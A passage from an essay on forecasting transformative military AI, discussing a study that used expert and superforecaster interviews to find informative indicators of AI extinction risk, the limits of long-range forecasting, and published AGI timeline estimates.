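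The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for a probability of extinction, then for events at several dates that would change it, and then for the new probability if each event happened. An interviewee could earn $1,000 if the interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Few interviewees had practice writing proper forecasting questions, so a separate team wrote the 75 questions.

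Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used their answers, along with the rankings of five colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to choose a shorter list. In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts answered parts of the same survey. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent and the experts at 16.8 percent.

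The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change her mind. A question about an event that would change her mind completely scores low if she thinks the event almost certainly won't happen. The researchers report the score as a share of her total uncertainty about the large question. On such a scale, the invented weak indicator above removes about 3 percent of the official's uncertainty and the strong one about 15 percent.

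Real questions mostly did worse:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050 and the world responds badly | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| AI enters nuclear command, causes a nuclear incident or becomes a main worry of nuclear experts by 2030 | 0.68% | Not asked |
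| No AI system by 2070 is both generally capable and reliably aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test by 2030 (from Metaculus) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI arms race without a clear winner by 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The main result is a comparison of questions from the interviews with ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

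The method probably finds better questions, since the interviewers, unlike the platforms, were looking for informative ones. The factor of nine is much less certain. Only seven or eight superforecasters took part in the comparison, so one person could dominate an average. The question about people shut out of banks and elections came first for 2030 largely because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimated chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The experts saw only two of the popular questions, and they found one of them, on human-level AI, more informative than most of the institute's own.

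Two of the institute's questions were about the military, and both show how hard it is to turn a good idea into a good indicator. The expert behind the nuclear question was thinking of countries that let AI take part in launch decisions. As written, the question would resolve as yes if just one serving official of a nuclear power said the country planned to put an AI system into its launch procedure, or if a government blamed its AI for a nuclear incident. It would also resolve as yes if AI became a main worry of nuclear experts while US government spending on AI reached 0.1 percent of GDP (now about $30 billion a year). The superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 18 percent, and a yes would have made them about one and a half times as worried about extinction.

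The arms race question would resolve yes if the American and Chinese governments each invested at least 0.5 percent of GDP in AI research over two years, while joint research papers fell by half and neither economy pulled far ahead. It would also resolve yes if private investment was very high and no technology company was dominant, so a boom in commercial AI could produce a yes without any military competition. Superforecasters put the probability at 39 percent and experts at 38 percent. Because the two groups almost agreed on this question but differed nearly 70-fold on extinction, even a perfect forecast of the arms race could not have shown which group was right about extinction.

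The low scores do not prove that either question would be a poor indicator of transformative military AI, since an arms race might reveal little about human extinction but a lot about the balance of power. Nobody seems to have published a similar study with military power as the large question. The work involved may be one reason, as the institute needed more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers.

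McCaslin and colleagues also partly addressed the problem of related indicators. They asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the best questions, which avoided assuming that the events were independent. If all four events happened, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would have risen to 10.7 times its starting level. If none did, it would have fallen to 0.3 times that level.

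The experts expected to learn much more from events after 2030 than from earlier ones. On average, they expected questions for 2050 to 2070 to remove 5.9 percent of their uncertainty, compared with 0.63 percent for questions due by 2030. The superforecasters expected little difference between the two periods. If the experts are right, an official who waits only 18 months for an answer, as Foretell's did, should expect to learn very little about a change that may be decades away.

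Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the study's large question and four of its best indicators, with a pair of conditional questions for each indicator. From 2030 on, the institute could ask people whether learning the answers had changed their minds as much as those people had predicted.

### Short-term and long-range accuracy

The second premise holds only if crowds can tell a 12 percent chance from a 30 percent chance. Crowd forecasts have generally been more accurate than forecasts based on past trends or equal odds, but strong indicators are rare events, so a track record on them builds slowly. If a crowd gives ten separate events a 30 percent chance each, about three should happen. But if the true chance of each was only 12 percent, three or more would still happen about one time in nine, and the crowd would look reliable. The scoring flaw that rewards high early forecasts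 on questions with a deadline would also inflate the crowd's forecasts, and an official who trusted an inflated figure would raise her estimate for no reason.

The argument still depends on how well people judge the distant future, although it was also meant to avoid long-range forecasting by asking the crowd only about the near future. The official's 40 and 5 percent are judgments about what signs would precede a military revolution years away. Nobody can derive them from past frequencies, because transformative military AI has never arrived before.

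The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes Mike Horowitz and Philip Tetlock as writing that most experts predicting events five years ahead did only marginally better than "dart-throwing chimps." The National Intelligence Council was then trying to look 15 to 20 years ahead. In 1997 it predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. The prediction came true because an American invasion removed him, but the council could have been right without expecting an invasion.

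Tetlock later found much better results on a subject more favorable to long-range forecasting. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyzed forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the chances of nuclear proliferation and border changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Such changes are rare and slow, and the researchers chose them to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

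The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that a forecaster gave a higher figure to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the hardest proliferation task, looking 25 years ahead, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. Borders were harder to forecast, and even the 5-year forecasts scored only 0.86. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, an article on these results, suggests that a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters explains them.

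These figures are impressive, but the AUC only measures ranking. Someone who gave 4 percent to every future nuclear power and 2 percent to every other country would score a perfect 1, although 4 percent would be a very poor forecast for a country that went on to build a bomb. The official needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. McCaslin and colleagues, who cite the same research, describe the long-range forecasts as better than simple extrapolation on some questions but much less accurate than forecasts for the next two years.

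Nuclear proliferation was also easier to forecast than military AI. The forecasters could compare dozens of countries, the technology was 40 years old, and a country that wanted a bomb usually spent many years getting one. Transformative military AI can arrive only once. The specialists' lead over the generalists also grew as the proliferation forecasts reached further ahead, which is discouraging for platforms that relied on volunteers from every field.

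Other long-range forecasting records are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives examples from the 1970s and 1980s. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. That was a good forecast, but population changes slowly and is well measured. Many of the other forecasts were too vague to judge. Open Philanthropy adds that a government agency may stop measuring something reliably long before a forecast falls due, and Foretell lost its spending data in less than a year.

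The most direct evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but they had remained far apart on the long-run risks from AI after months of discussion. This is one reason Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, doubt that short-term skill carries over to unprecedented events. Their RAND review covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AI models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it.

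Two groups in the tournament with equal short-term records gave very different long-run answers, so an official cannot use a good short-term record alone to decide whom to believe about AI in 2040. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-run questions, since both groups might be better at them than people without it.

### Jumps and secrets

Someone who expects a sudden jump in AI would object that the warning signs may never appear. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a company could make years of progress in months, before any army bought the result. Contracts, exports and drone attacks would look normal until after the balance of power had shifted.

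In the worked example, suppose that half of the ways transformative military AI could arrive are sudden in this sense, so that the strong indicator is no more likely in those cases than if transformative military AI were not coming. The indicator's probability if transformative military AI is coming then falls from 40 to 22.5 percent. If the indicator occurs, the official's estimate still rises to 53 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate falls only to 17 percent, rather than 14. A year without the indicator should therefore reassure her only about half as much as before, while seeing it should still raise her estimate by most of the original amount.

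Other researchers expect AI to speed up research gradually, first slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, leaving traces at each stage. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves and how long a task they can finish alone. That task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Both measures are better early signs than military contracts because they come earlier in the chain of events. However, the most useful data on how much AI research AI systems do belong to the AI companies.

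Secrecy raises a similar difficulty and can even reverse the meaning of an indicator. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. If the Pentagon thought an AI program could decide a war, it might move the program into the classified budget, and the public contract total that Foretell tracked would fall. An official could then mistake the lower total for a loss of interest when interest had actually grown.

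A large AI program needs chips, electricity and skilled people, which are harder to hide. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment among the most reliable signals they reviewed. These signals show that somebody is building powerful AI, but not whether an army is planning to use it.

### Targets and disagreements about meaning

An indicator can also become less informative when people have a reason to make it look good. If Congress judged the Pentagon by its AI spending, the Pentagon would label more projects as AI. The indicator would then be more likely to occur even without transformative military AI. If that probability rose from 5 to 25 percent for the strong indicator, seeing it occur would raise the official's estimate from 20 percent to only 29 percent, instead of 67 percent.

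This can happen quickly with AI tests. The AI model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, when researchers introduced it in 2020. Three years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. But Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from the exam 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. Much of the progress was surely real, since later models also did well on newer tests, but it was impossible to tell how much from the MMLU score alone.

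Forecasts can change behavior. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip, and the industry then planned its investments around it. A public forecast that China was about to field transformative military AI could lead the United States to spend more, and that spending would look like evidence that the forecast was right.

The usual remedy for manipulation is to watch several indicators and replace those that people have learned to influence. The platforms' own metrics were probably safe from it, because officials hardly used the forecasts and nobody had much reason to distort a figure such as the share of software jobs that were remote.

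Disagreement is harder to deal with when people agree about an event but disagree about what it means, which Page calls a factor disagreement. The lithography forecasts are an example. RAND's crowd gave China a 45 percent chance of producing EUV machines by 2030, and its experts gave 10 percent. One analyst might think transformative military AI is more likely if China can make its own advanced chips, because two well-supplied rivals will race. Another with the same forecast might think it less likely, because neither rival could then gain a decisive lead.

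Suppose both analysts start with a 20 percent probability that transformative military AI is coming. The first gives China a 60 percent chance of success if it is coming and 40 percent if it isn't, and the second reverses those figures.

| | Estimate using the experts' 10% | Estimate using the crowd's 45% |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 16% | 20% |
| Second analyst | 26% | 21% |

Moving from the experts' forecast to the crowd's raises one analyst's estimate and lowers the other's.

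In the institute's study, some answers would have moved the experts and the superforecasters in opposite directions. If no capable and reliably aligned AI system existed by 2070, the experts would have become one and a half times as worried about extinction, while the superforecasters would have become slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have taken the lack of such a system as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. If small groups were soon able to make extinction-level viruses, the superforecasters would have become more worried and the experts less.

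A crowd can make such disagreements visible, but it can't remove them. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one person borrow another's set of indicators, fill in her own probabilities and see what follows. A companion essay, *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, recommends conditional questions where markets can't settle on a good forecast, as with very long-run questions. The two analysts in the lithography example would at least learn that they agreed about lithography. Their numbers would still be opinions, however, and people find such numbers hard to produce. McCaslin and colleagues report that superforecasters' initial conditional forecasts often contradicted their other answers.

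### Asking the long-range question directly

An official could skip the indicators and look up forecasts of advanced AI itself. Sarma and colleagues collected the main estimates in early 2026. Each date is a central estimate.

| Source | What has to happen | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | AGI under the site's rules | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
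| Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| The same survey | Full automation of labor | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AGI | About 2027 | About 2030 (late 2025) |

All but one of these moved closer. The Metaculus median moved by about 37 years in less than six years, which was a sensible response to fast progress but gives reason to doubt the exact date. It may well have moved again since. The evidence can also change quickly. ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test designed to resist memorization, came out in 2025, and by February 2026 the best AI system that Sarma and colleagues list, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored about 85 percent.

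Much of the spread in these dates comes from how the events are defined. In the survey, the same researchers put the automation of every job 69 years after machines that can do every task better than people, although such machines could presumably automate every job. Metaculus has to write rules that an administrator can apply, and its version of AGI is easier to reach than many others, so its dates should be earlier. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift toward earlier dates as a strong signal and any particular date as a weak one.

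An AGI forecast also stops short of military power. Suppose the official accepts a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033. She thinks that if it arrives by then, there is a 60 percent chance that AI will change the balance of power by 2040, and otherwise a 5 percent chance. Her estimate is

(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 33 percent.

If she changes the 60 percent to 20, the result is 13 percent, with the same crowd forecast.

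Some historical evidence supports the lower figure. American factories needed two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have gained most from new technologies by spreading them widely, even when others invented them. An army may adopt new technology more slowly than a factory because it has to test weapons, retrain officers and replace equipment. But software spreads much faster than electric motors did, and an AI system could be dangerous in cyberwar before it met any definition of AGI.

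One Metaculus question comes close to addressing transformative military AI. In July 2024, one of the five leading questions on the site was whether an AI company would be a military power five years after AGI. The question assumes that AGI has arrived, so it covers the step from AGI to military power, which forecasts of AGI's arrival date leave out. It cannot resolve until five years after AGI arrives, so forecasters will not be scored until about 2038 if the median forecast of 2033 is right.

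Sarma and colleagues would rather officials use long-range forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and they could treat the early arrival of AGI the same way. This is good advice when preparation is cheap or would be useful even if AGI doesn't arrive early, as with hiring people who can test AI systems. It is less helpful to an official deciding whether to replace a fleet of crewed aircraft, which costs so much that she needs at least a rough probability first.
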